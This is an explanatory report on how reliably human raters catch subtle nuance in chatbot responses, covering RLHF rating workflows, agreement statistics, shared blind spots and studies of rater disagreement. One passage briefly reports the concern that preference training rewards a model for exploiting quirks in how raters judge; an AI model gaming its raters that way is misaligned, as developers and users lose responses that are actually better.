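# Can human raters reliably recognise subtle contextual nuance in language model responses?

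## What do raters do, and what would it mean for them to miss a nuance?

Developers of language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. A rater reads a prompt (the user's request) and one or more responses, then records which response is better or how good each one is. Developers use these judgments to train models and to compare them with one another. Many raters are lay raters, who have no training in the subject of the response and often find the work through crowdwork platforms, websites that offer small paid tasks. Expert raters have professional or academic training in the subject, such as doctors who judge medical answers.

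A model can learn from a rater's judgment only the distinctions the rater made. Suppose two responses read equally well, but one is wrong for the person who asked. A rater who doesn't see the difference is effectively choosing at random, so the judgment doesn't train the model to prefer the better answer.

### How a judgment becomes training

Raters usually do a preference comparison, in which they read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and often by how much. In a typical case, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, offered raters five options from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Alternatively, raters score each response alone, say from 1 to 5, or against a rubric, a written list of separate criteria.

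OpenAI used several of these at once for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface in which raters gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Raters also ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

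The comparisons are then used to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one (a later section gives the formula). In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT, the reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and the final step used another 31,000 prompts with no human judgments. So the step that changes the language model uses the reward model's predictions of what raters would prefer instead of judgments from the raters themselves.

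Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took a similar route. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) set out the aim of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, and found that models learned much better from ranked preferences than from imitating good examples. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) also used comparisons to score models. Raters chatted with two models at once, and the researchers converted each model's share of wins into an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Public chatbot leaderboards use the same kind of conversion.

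The number of raters per item varies. A single rater judged most of the InstructGPT comparisons, because using more would have cost too much. Research benchmarks typically use three to five ratings per example and a majority vote, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

### What raters know, and how long they have

The OpenAI and Anthropic projects of 2022 differ in whose requests the raters judged, which matters a good deal for nuance. InstructGPT's raters, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, mostly judged requests that strangers had sent to OpenAI. They had to infer what the stranger wanted, and OpenAI told them to skip a task if the request was very unclear or if they lacked the expertise to judge it. They could not see where the prompt came from or what would happen to the answer. OpenAI at first had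 them mark responses as "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

Anthropic's raters typed their own messages and chose between two responses at every turn of the conversation. Raters who write the messages seem well placed to judge whether a response fits, except that a person who is paid to chat may be asking about a problem they don't have.

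OpenAI asked for truthful responses, but it told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations. Anthropic told its raters to fact-check specific claims and to be very careful not to reward falsehoods, but Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking. Pay may be one reason, since most of their comparisons came from workers on Amazon's MTurk, which pays by the task. The researchers note that this encouraged quicker conversations.

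Google's guidance for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, was even more relaxed. Raters could grade some answers from what they already knew or from a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check", and they sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that quotes the newspaper's reporting, describes a Gemini rater whose time limit was cut from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more. These accounts come from workers unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, and other teams may well have had more time.

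Drawing on leaked internal documents, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reported that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian summary of the reporting, the rater first writes one sentence on what the user is trying to achieve. The rater then compares four responses, names at least three points on which they meet or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants, scores each from 1 to 7 and justifies the choice in writing. Medical, legal and financial answers without sources get extra scrutiny.

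Raters on this project sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which InstructGPT's raters never had. A filter first removes personal information to protect the user, but some of what it removes may determine whether a response fits. One rater, who earns more than $50 an hour, said the guidelines also change often and can be hard to reconcile with one another, according to the same reporting, cited in Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*.

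Developers disagree about whether raters may get help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model project that let raters use search engines and other language models under strict guidelines, and discarded pairs that a rater could not decide. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI's contractors lose their jobs for using AI, on projects that can involve more than 10,000 people. The same article quotes a contractor who has worked for several firms and admits to choosing at random or picking the worse answer on purpose. Such ratings don't show what people are able to notice, and developers can't easily separate them from honest mistakes in the data.

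### Three things a rater can miss

A contextual nuance is a small feature of a response whose value depends on who is asking, why, and in what situation. A rater can miss a nuance in several ways, and avoiding them takes different abilities.

One kind of nuance is how well a response fits the asker's situation. Anthropic's instructions to raters gave the example that someone who describes a painful personal problem may want empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a short answer and no chatter. A response can fit well without being correct. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally try out models, gave six raters a description of a fictional programmer, a coding request and two responses. It told them that correctness was not the criterion and asked which response served that programmer better, on points such as tone and how well it suited the programmer's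 way of working.

The other two are the precision of a claim and its correctness in a specialised field. One made-up response in Anthropic's instructions shows how they differ. A user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The response claims that 70% of owners with several pets have such problems, and that feeding the animals right next to each other "always has great results". The statistic and the word "always" are failures of precision because they claim more than anyone could back up, and a rater can become suspicious of them without knowing anything about pets. The feeding advice is also bad, but a rater has to know something about animals or look it up to catch that.

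How hard an error is to spot is separate from what kind of error it is. In *CRITICEVAL*, a test of how well language models criticise responses, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people sort errors into three groups. Obvious errors are easy to spot and correct, like a plainly misused word in a translation. Complex errors are hard to correct whether or not they are easy to spot; the paper's example is a faulty step in a chain of reasoning. Subtle errors are hard to spot but usually easier to correct than complex ones; the paper's example is a slight misunderstanding of the context in ordinary chat.

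Errors tend to be subtler in better responses. In low-quality responses, about 75% of the errors were obvious and 9% were subtle, while in high-quality responses 20% were obvious and 48% were subtle. So a rater who did well on a weak model's output has a different task on a strong model's output, even if the instructions stay the same. These figures come from models of 2024 and earlier. People sorted the errors, so any error that none of them noticed is missing from the count, and the true share of subtle errors is, if anything, higher.

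### A constructed example: ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets

In an invented example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure tablets". The first response is fluent and reassuring, and says that ibuprofen is generally safe with blood pressure tablets at the dose on the packet for a few days. The second response asks which tablets the user takes, and adds that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when combined with some blood pressure tablets. The pharmacology here is simplified general knowledge and doesn't come from the rating studies.

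"Blood pressure tablets" covers several families of drugs. ACE inhibitors such as ramipril, and the related angiotensin receptor blockers such as losartan, relax the small vessels that carry blood out of the kidney's filters. Ibuprofen tends to narrow the vessels that carry blood in. Diuretics, or water tablets, reduce the amount of fluid in circulation. If someone takes ibuprofen with a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, the pressure in the filters can drop far enough to injure the kidneys. The risk is higher for people who are old or dehydrated, or whose kidneys are already weak. Amlodipine, which belongs to another family, carries much less of this risk.

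This example involves all three kinds of nuance: fit, precision and correctness. The prompt is underspecified because the user said "my" tablets without naming them, which leaves out the information that decides which response is best. A rater attending to fit would see why the second response opens with a question. If the user had mentioned amlodipine two messages earlier, the same question would be a mistake, and the first response might be better. The word "generally" is imprecise because it extends a claim that is true of some tablets to all of them. Correctness depends on the kidney mechanism, which most lay raters have no reason to know.

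The three also depend on each other. Anthropic told raters that an assistant should ask for more information only if it is relevant. Judging whether the tablet's name is relevant takes knowledge of pharmacology, so a rater without that knowledge could follow the instruction faithfully and mark the second response down for asking for it. In CriticEval's terms, the first response contains a subtle error, because the error is hard to see and one extra sentence would fix it.

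Even a rater who picks the second response may have missed that ibuprofen can also raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of many of these tablets, which neither response mentions. Or the rater may have chosen the second response only because it sounded cautious. A preference comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently other raters, or the same rater later, repeat a judgment. Researchers test it by giving the same item to a second person and measuring their agreement, often with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They also test it by asking the same person to judge the item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden.

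A judgment is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. If ten raters see the ibuprofen pair and all prefer the reassuring answer, their judgments are perfectly reliable but still wrong for a user on ramipril and a diuretic. If they split five and five, the result for a developer who pays for one rating depends on which rater gave it.

Testing whether raters reliably recognise nuance requires checking both whether they agree with each other and whether they are right. Random errors cancel out over many ratings, so a developer can reduce them by adding raters. Systematic errors remain because they lean in the same direction. A test of reliability can't expose an error that all the raters share, because they agree just as much when they all miss a nuance as when they all catch it.

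Checking validity requires an outside standard, which is easier to find for some nuances than for others. A pharmacist can settle the kidney question, and a programmer can run the code. The best judge of fit is usually the person who asked, who is seldom the rater. Overall "quality" is even harder to check because, as Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) point out in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, nobody can measure it directly. They had the same students score responses singly and choose between them in pairs. The two sets of labels were related, but different enough that the two formats may be measuring different things.

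In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers warned against testing a model on the same group of raters whose judgments had trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, but not that their judgments capture what anyone cares about. The training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirk in how they judge.

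## How often do raters agree, and what does agreement prove?

Developers rarely have an independent way to check each judgment, such as asking a pharmacist or running a program, so they usually measure how much raters agree with one another. Inferring what raters notice from how much they agree requires an assumption about how their mistakes are related, and that assumption is often wrong.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

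Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. If two raters compare 100 pairs of responses and pick the same winner in 73 of them, they agree 73% of the time. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about half the pairs, so 73% is only about 23 percentage points better than chance.

Kappa corrects for the matches that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

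Kappa is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the most they could achieve above chance. When raters choose between two responses and pick each side equally often, chance agreement is 50%. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, so the raters got 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By a common convention, researchers call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

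Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each answer. If nearly all the answers are the same, percentage agreement can be very high while kappa is close to zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations that a language model had produced. They agreed on 92.6% of their judgments, but their kappa was 0.067 because almost everything they checked was correct. Raters who each answer "correct" about 96% of the time would agree on about 92% of items by chance, almost as often as the experts did. The experts scored 0.853 on an adjusted kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%.

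The two kappas describe the same judgments. The experts nearly always gave the same answer, but when one thought an annotation was wrong, the others rarely agreed. Rare, subtle flaws in chatbot responses create the same problem. Raters can agree on most items because most items are fine, and the percentage of agreement hardly changes whether or not they catch the flaws.

How ties are counted can also change the agreement rate a lot. A well-known 2023 study found about 80% agreement between language models and crowdworkers. *Style Over Substance* (2023) pointed out that this figure left out ties and inconsistent votes, and that the same study reported about 60% with them included. Ties are often cases where the two responses differ only slightly, so leaving them out removes many of the items that would test whether raters notice nuance.

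### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every comparison has one right answer and both raters find it with the same probability, p. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one rater doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. With only two options, the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 73%, p is about 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because two raters who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right. Choosing 84% assumes that raters do better than chance, which the agreement figure can't confirm.

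If raters were right 84% of the time, a majority vote could correct most of their mistakes. This follows from the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), which assumes that voters err independently and that each is right with the same probability above one half. Under these conditions, a majority of an odd number of voters (three or more) is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With five raters who are each right 84% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

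If each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that the majority is wrong more often than a single voter, and that adding voters brings it closer to being wrong every time.

### When raters miss the same thing

Suppose one response has a subtle flaw in 20% of the items. Each rater catches the flaw 10% of the time and otherwise prefers the flawed response. On the other 80% of items, each rater is right 95% of the time.

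If 20% of items have a subtle flaw that each rater catches 10% of the time, and each rater judges the other 80% correctly 95% of the time, then each rater is right on 78% of all items (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95). Two raters agree on 82% of the subtle items (0.1² + 0.9²), mostly because both miss the flaw, and on 90.5% of the ordinary items (0.95² + 0.05²), so they agree on about 89% overall. A developer who saw only the 89% and assumed the raters' mistakes were independent would conclude that each rater was right 94% of the time.

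| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 73% | 89% |
| Kappa, if raters pick each side equally often | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 97% | 80% |

So the raters who agree with each other more are less accurate, and taking a majority vote hardly improves their accuracy. The majority of five such raters is right on 99.9% of the ordinary items but on under 1% of the subtle ones. With five hundred raters, the majority would still be right only about 80% of the time overall.

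Condorcet's theorem explains this if we apply it to each kind of item separately. Voting helps on ordinary items because each rater is right more than half the time. On subtle items each rater is right far less than half the time, so the majority outvotes the few who judge correctly. The raters in this example don't copy each other, and their mistakes are related only because the same items are hard for all of them, as the ibuprofen question would be for lay raters.

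The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers have found unanimous mistakes in real data. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had crowdworkers label whether texts were consistent or inconsistent. Of the items that the workers unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the researchers' corrected ones. Under a majority vote, these labels would have looked the most reliable. The researchers attributed the mistakes to inattention, so raters can make the same mistake even when they have the knowledge to avoid it. Overall agreement among these workers was close to chance, which would at least have warned a developer about the dataset as a whole.

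Instructions can also lead raters to make the same mistake. An opinion piece in Hindustan Times describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If a rubric covers only the accuracy of the stated facts, every rater who follows it will pass the answer.

### What raters agree on in practice

Agreement on realistic conversation is much lower than in either worked example. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset built at the freelancing company Upwork. Professional script writers wrote dialogues about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. Language models then wrote their own versions of the next message at each point in a dialogue. Five raters compared each model's message with the writer's, without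 knowing where either came from. They rated how closely the content matched on a scale from 1 to 5 and how closely the style matched on a three-level scale. They also answered yes or no to whether the model's message was a reasonable way to continue.

The average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The paper calls this moderate agreement, although a kappa of 0.33 is usually labelled "fair".

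Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scale and is weak evidence of what raters noticed. In one dialogue from the dataset, a student asks how much money Janet has left after spending $3 of her $5 and getting $1.50 back. The writer's reply gives the answer, $3.50, and offers to explain it. The model's reply works through the sum and reaches the same answer. The instructions capped the content score at 3 when a model's message contains all the same information but is wordier. One rater gave it a 2, meaning "very little overlap". Another could easily give it a 3, and the two would count as disagreeing even though both had understood the messages.

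The researchers had already found problems of this kind in pilot studies. Raters said a five-point scale for style was confusing, and they struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers therefore cut the style scale to three levels and made reasonableness a yes/no question. These changes probably made raters more consistent, but a yes/no answer can't record that one acceptable reply fits slightly better than another. Every real model scored above 80% of the maximum for reasonableness, so that question barely distinguished them.

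Other raters have agreed almost perfectly. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 responses from 0 to 100. The questions covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The lowest correlation for any pair was 0.939.

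Part of the gap comes from how the two studies measured agreement. If one rater always scores eight points above another, their correlation is still perfect, but a kappa that counts only exact matches would treat every item as a disagreement. Tiwari also reports a reliability of 0.996, but that is for the average of all nine raters' scores, which is more stable than any one rater's scores.

The responses probably explain more of it. Tiwari's came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny and very weak by current standards, so many of its failures were presumably obvious to anyone. UPHELD included much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3, whose messages usually made sense. CriticEval likewise found that errors are mostly obvious in weak responses and more often subtle in strong ones.

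UPHELD offers a better test of this explanation because its raters also judged two kinds of message the researchers added as checks. One was a random message unrelated to the conversation, and the other was the writer's own message reworded by GPT-4o. The raters agreed most on these two. The raters and instructions were the same throughout, so the most likely reason is that the right answer was more obvious.

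An AI judge, a language model that rates responses, also matched human scores less often when people disagreed. When all five UPHELD raters gave the same score, a judge using a five-point scale matched it 63% of the time. When only two of the five gave the most common score, the judge matched that score 34% of the time. Subasic and colleagues take this as a sign that the items people disagree on are harder to rate.

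Agreement also depends on what raters have to judge. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. It used Krippendorff's alpha to measure their agreement. Alpha is related to kappa, and it can handle ordered scales and raters who haven't all judged the same items. Raters agreed much more about similarity of form (alpha = 0.61) than about similarity of meaning (alpha = 0.33), and many of the nuances are in the meaning.

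*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that high agreement generally means that a task is well defined and that raters can consistently notice the differences between texts. Low agreement can mean that the task is vague or that the differences aren't reliable. This fits the UPHELD results well. However, raters who share a blind spot can agree with each other while missing the same differences.

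Near-perfect agreement on a 100-point scale is unusual, and Tiwari's result needs to be confirmed with a second group of raters. Even if it is confirmed, it shows only that people can agree about the output of a very weak model, not that they would agree about the differences between two strong ones.

### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters may disagree because their judgments are noisy or because each consistently applies a different standard. Researchers can begin to distinguish these causes by having each rater judge the same item again.

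*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* suggests that each rater applies a steady standard, but that standards differ between raters. The researchers showed raters some pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. No rater's score moved by more than one point, even though the raters often disagreed with one another. This is a lenient test, since two random scores on an evenly used five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. But random scores wouldn't pass it on every repeat, so these raters were not guessing.

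Preferences between chatbot responses look less stable. When the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. By the formula used earlier, people who pick their settled preference 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choice at this rate. If people are this inconsistent with themselves, a good deal of the disagreement between raters could be noise.

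Participants were less consistent when they saw only a small difference. Where they had first called a response "slightly better", they favoured the same response again in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%). With so few comparisons, that rate can't be distinguished from the 50% expected by chance. In the other 46 comparisons, the rate works out at 74%.

The researchers responded by testing models only on the "much better" judgments. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs dependable labels, but it removes the comparisons in which people thought the difference was small, so a model could do well without recognising any subtle difference.

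People label more consistently when the categories are clearer. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person sorted news articles by topic and later did it again without seeing the earlier labels. The two sets of labels agreed with an alpha of about 0.80. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same task twice and scored 0.93.

Raters can be this consistent and still be inaccurate. Tiwari had two small AI judges score every response three times. One gave 97.3% of the responses the same score all three times, and the other gave 92.3% the same score. Yet their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Both judges also scored the responses more generously than people did, one of them by an average of 23 points out of 100.

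### How many raters an item needs

Averaging several ratings reduces noise at a predictable rate. If r is the correlation between two individual raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings by language models, applied this formula to an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings that people had rated for creativity. Two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.39, but the average of eight raters' scores had a reliability of 0.84. Averaging can therefore produce a dependable score from individual ratings that look poor, but it doesn't remove any blind spot the raters share.

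More raters per item also cost money, so a developer with a fixed budget has to cover fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined this trade-off by simulating evaluations with different numbers of items and raters. The Decoder covered the study in a news report on how benchmarks ignore disagreement.

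The simulation creates human ratings that follow the patterns in real datasets, then creates answers for two imaginary models. Model A's answers follow the same pattern as the human ratings, while model B's have some random noise added, so A is better by design. The researchers checked whether a statistical test would detect the difference, using totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and between one and 500 raters per item.

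For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models gave a reliable result with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total. This almost always took more than ten raters per item, well above the customary three to five. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google, recommends rating more items to see whether a model matches the majority vote, and using more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

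This first simulation treated each item's ratings as independent of every other item's, but a harsh rater tends to be harsh on every item. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked raters across items and found that evaluations therefore need more ratings. For a dataset of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. For a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure based on the spread of ratings.

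The follow-up also shows that the advice for majority votes depends on the data. The cheapest reliable design used one rater per item for the toxic comments and 40 per item for the safety conversations.

Other research is similarly divided. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. The second study had only three ratings per item to draw on, so it couldn't test whether ten would have done better. Still, it supports the idea behind InstructGPT's use of a single rater for most comparisons. If mistakes are random, they can cancel out across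 many items as well as across many raters of one item.

None of this research tests whether raters catch subtle errors. The datasets in *Forest vs Tree* mostly cover questions such as whether a comment is toxic or offensive, where researchers also want to know how much opinions vary. The simulation also treats the human ratings as correct, so a reliable result means that another set of similar raters would pick the same model as the winner. If those raters tend to miss a drug interaction, for example, adding more of them would make the wrong result easier to reproduce.

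### How often researchers report agreement

Many papers that rely on human ratings don't report how far the raters agreed. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers in which people judged longer pieces of generated text, all from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 46% reported agreement. Some of the others had a single rater, but the share was only 51% even among papers that reported having more than one.

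Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. About 30% of all papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Only 9% gave a standard error, confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty, and none had calculated in advance how many items they would need. About half included the raters' guidelines. Without them, a reader can't tell whether low agreement came from a hard question or a badly worded one.

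Papers seem to be reporting rater agreement more often. *Evaluation of Text Generation* cites an earlier review in which 18% of 135 papers reported it. *LongEval* (2023), which looked at human evaluation of long summaries, found that 12 of 44 papers (27%) did so. The two reviews covered different kinds of papers, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

The survey's own readers also had trouble agreeing. For each paper, they answered yes/no questions, such as whether it reported what raters earned. After three weeks of training, the three assistants matched the lead authors on 81% of these questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The questions concerned what a paper contained, and the people answering them had experience reading such papers, so UPHELD's 0.33 for the content, style and reasonableness of a chat message looks less alarming by comparison.

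Mei and colleagues don't think a reported agreement figure is enough to show that an evaluation is good, because low agreement can reflect real differences of opinion or unclear instructions. They also credited papers for reporting any information, without judging whether it was adequate, so their figures probably make reporting practices look better than they are.

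## When raters disagree, has someone missed something?

Two careful raters can prefer different responses for good reasons, so disagreement doesn't always mean that one of them missed something. Raters can also agree because they all missed the same nuance.

Suppose four raters compare the two ibuprofen responses and split two against two. The two who chose the reassuring response may have made a mistake because they didn't know that ibuprofen can injure the kidneys of someone on certain tablets. But perhaps all four knew this, and two of them chose the reassuring response because they dislike a chatbot that answers a question with another question. The raters may also have read the instructions differently, with some taking "more helpful" to mean "easier to act on" and others taking it to mean "safer". Or perhaps some of them had no settled view and would have chosen the other response an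 hour later.

Disagreement between raters looks the same to the developer whatever its cause, but the developer should respond to each cause differently. Mistakes need correcting, and vague instructions need rewriting. A real difference in what people want may be worth recording, while a choice that the rater wouldn't repeat contains very little information.

### Why raters split over chatbot responses

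In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagree in two large datasets of human preferences. The published versions of both datasets had only combined ratings, but the researchers obtained the individual ones.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four raters per pair. Each rater called one response significantly better or slightly better, or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each. They scored every response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers put them back.

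Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Kappa, weighted so that larger disagreements count for more, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

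The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, and agreed with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
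| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two layouts for a comparison of hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | A request to "pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | The wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
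| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two objections to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| The model's abilities | Whether "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" can be worked out | 4% | 4% |

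Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' errors. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, technical level or an underspecified prompt. In one example, a user asked for a role-play of a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database software). In one response, the model introduced itself as a robust server. The other response displayed the command prompt a real server would show. The user hadn't explained what the role-play was for, so raters could prefer either response without missing anything.

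### How many of these disagreements involve a missed nuance?

Errors still figured in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares are rough, since they would amount to only 7 and 12 pairs in a sample of 50. Zhang and colleagues also note that an error can divide raters either because one fails to detect it or because both see it but disagree about how much it matters.

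The researchers assigned the causes of disagreement themselves by reading the responses, and didn't ask the raters why they chose as they did. This probably makes errors look rarer than they are. Anyone can see that one response is seven times as long as the other, but only someone who knows the subject would notice a subtle medical or legal error. If the researchers missed such an error, they would have attributed the disagreement to length or format. They may also have attributed some disagreements to errors that didn't affect the raters' choices.

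Some of the categories that sound like taste also leave room for missed nuances. The person who asked about Schrödinger's cat had overheard the term and wasn't sure what it meant. One response said the thought experiment illustrated a problem with "the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics", and the other referred more simply to the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A rater who preferred the first may like technical detail, or may have overlooked the sign that a beginner was asking. "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" is easy to read as 3 × 9 − 7, which is 20, so a rater who accepted one response's claim that nobody could evaluate the expression arguably missed something.

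The finding that most disagreements aren't errors is convincing, but the raters may still have missed something relevant to the user.

### Raters with no settled view

Raters have to choose something even when they have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, as if they had no opinion.

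A rater who has no preference may still answer because the task requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues call this kind of answer a non-attitude. A developer can look for non-attitudes by showing the same rater the same item again later.

A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It can reflect real considerations, but it may change with the wording. In a classic experiment, people chose differently depending on whether they read about a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Researchers can therefore test for a constructed preference by rewording the question without changing its meaning and checking whether the rater's answer changes.

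A measurement artefact comes from the rating task itself, for example when a rater misreads the scale or favours whichever response appears first. Swapping the order of the responses can expose a bias towards the first one. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, fit the rater's other judgments, and predict what the rater chooses in practice.

Raters who interpret a criterion differently are harder to detect. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their meaning consistently and pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by interviewing raters or checking statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

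They looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent if the rater's scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points. More than 5% of raters met this threshold in both PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had scored exactly the same response to the same prompt from the same model, and the scores differed by 35 points on average.

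The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. In one, a rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 cases (32%) were constructed preferences, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same rater scored at 87 and 54. The rater may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the next. Four cases were measurement artefacts, and one was a genuine preference that hadn't fully formed.

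These are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The researchers also classified each case partly by the subject of the prompt. They counted all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine a real preference about them. But they didn't require the earlier conversation to match, and a polite "You're welcome!" might deserve a better score after good advice than after bad advice.

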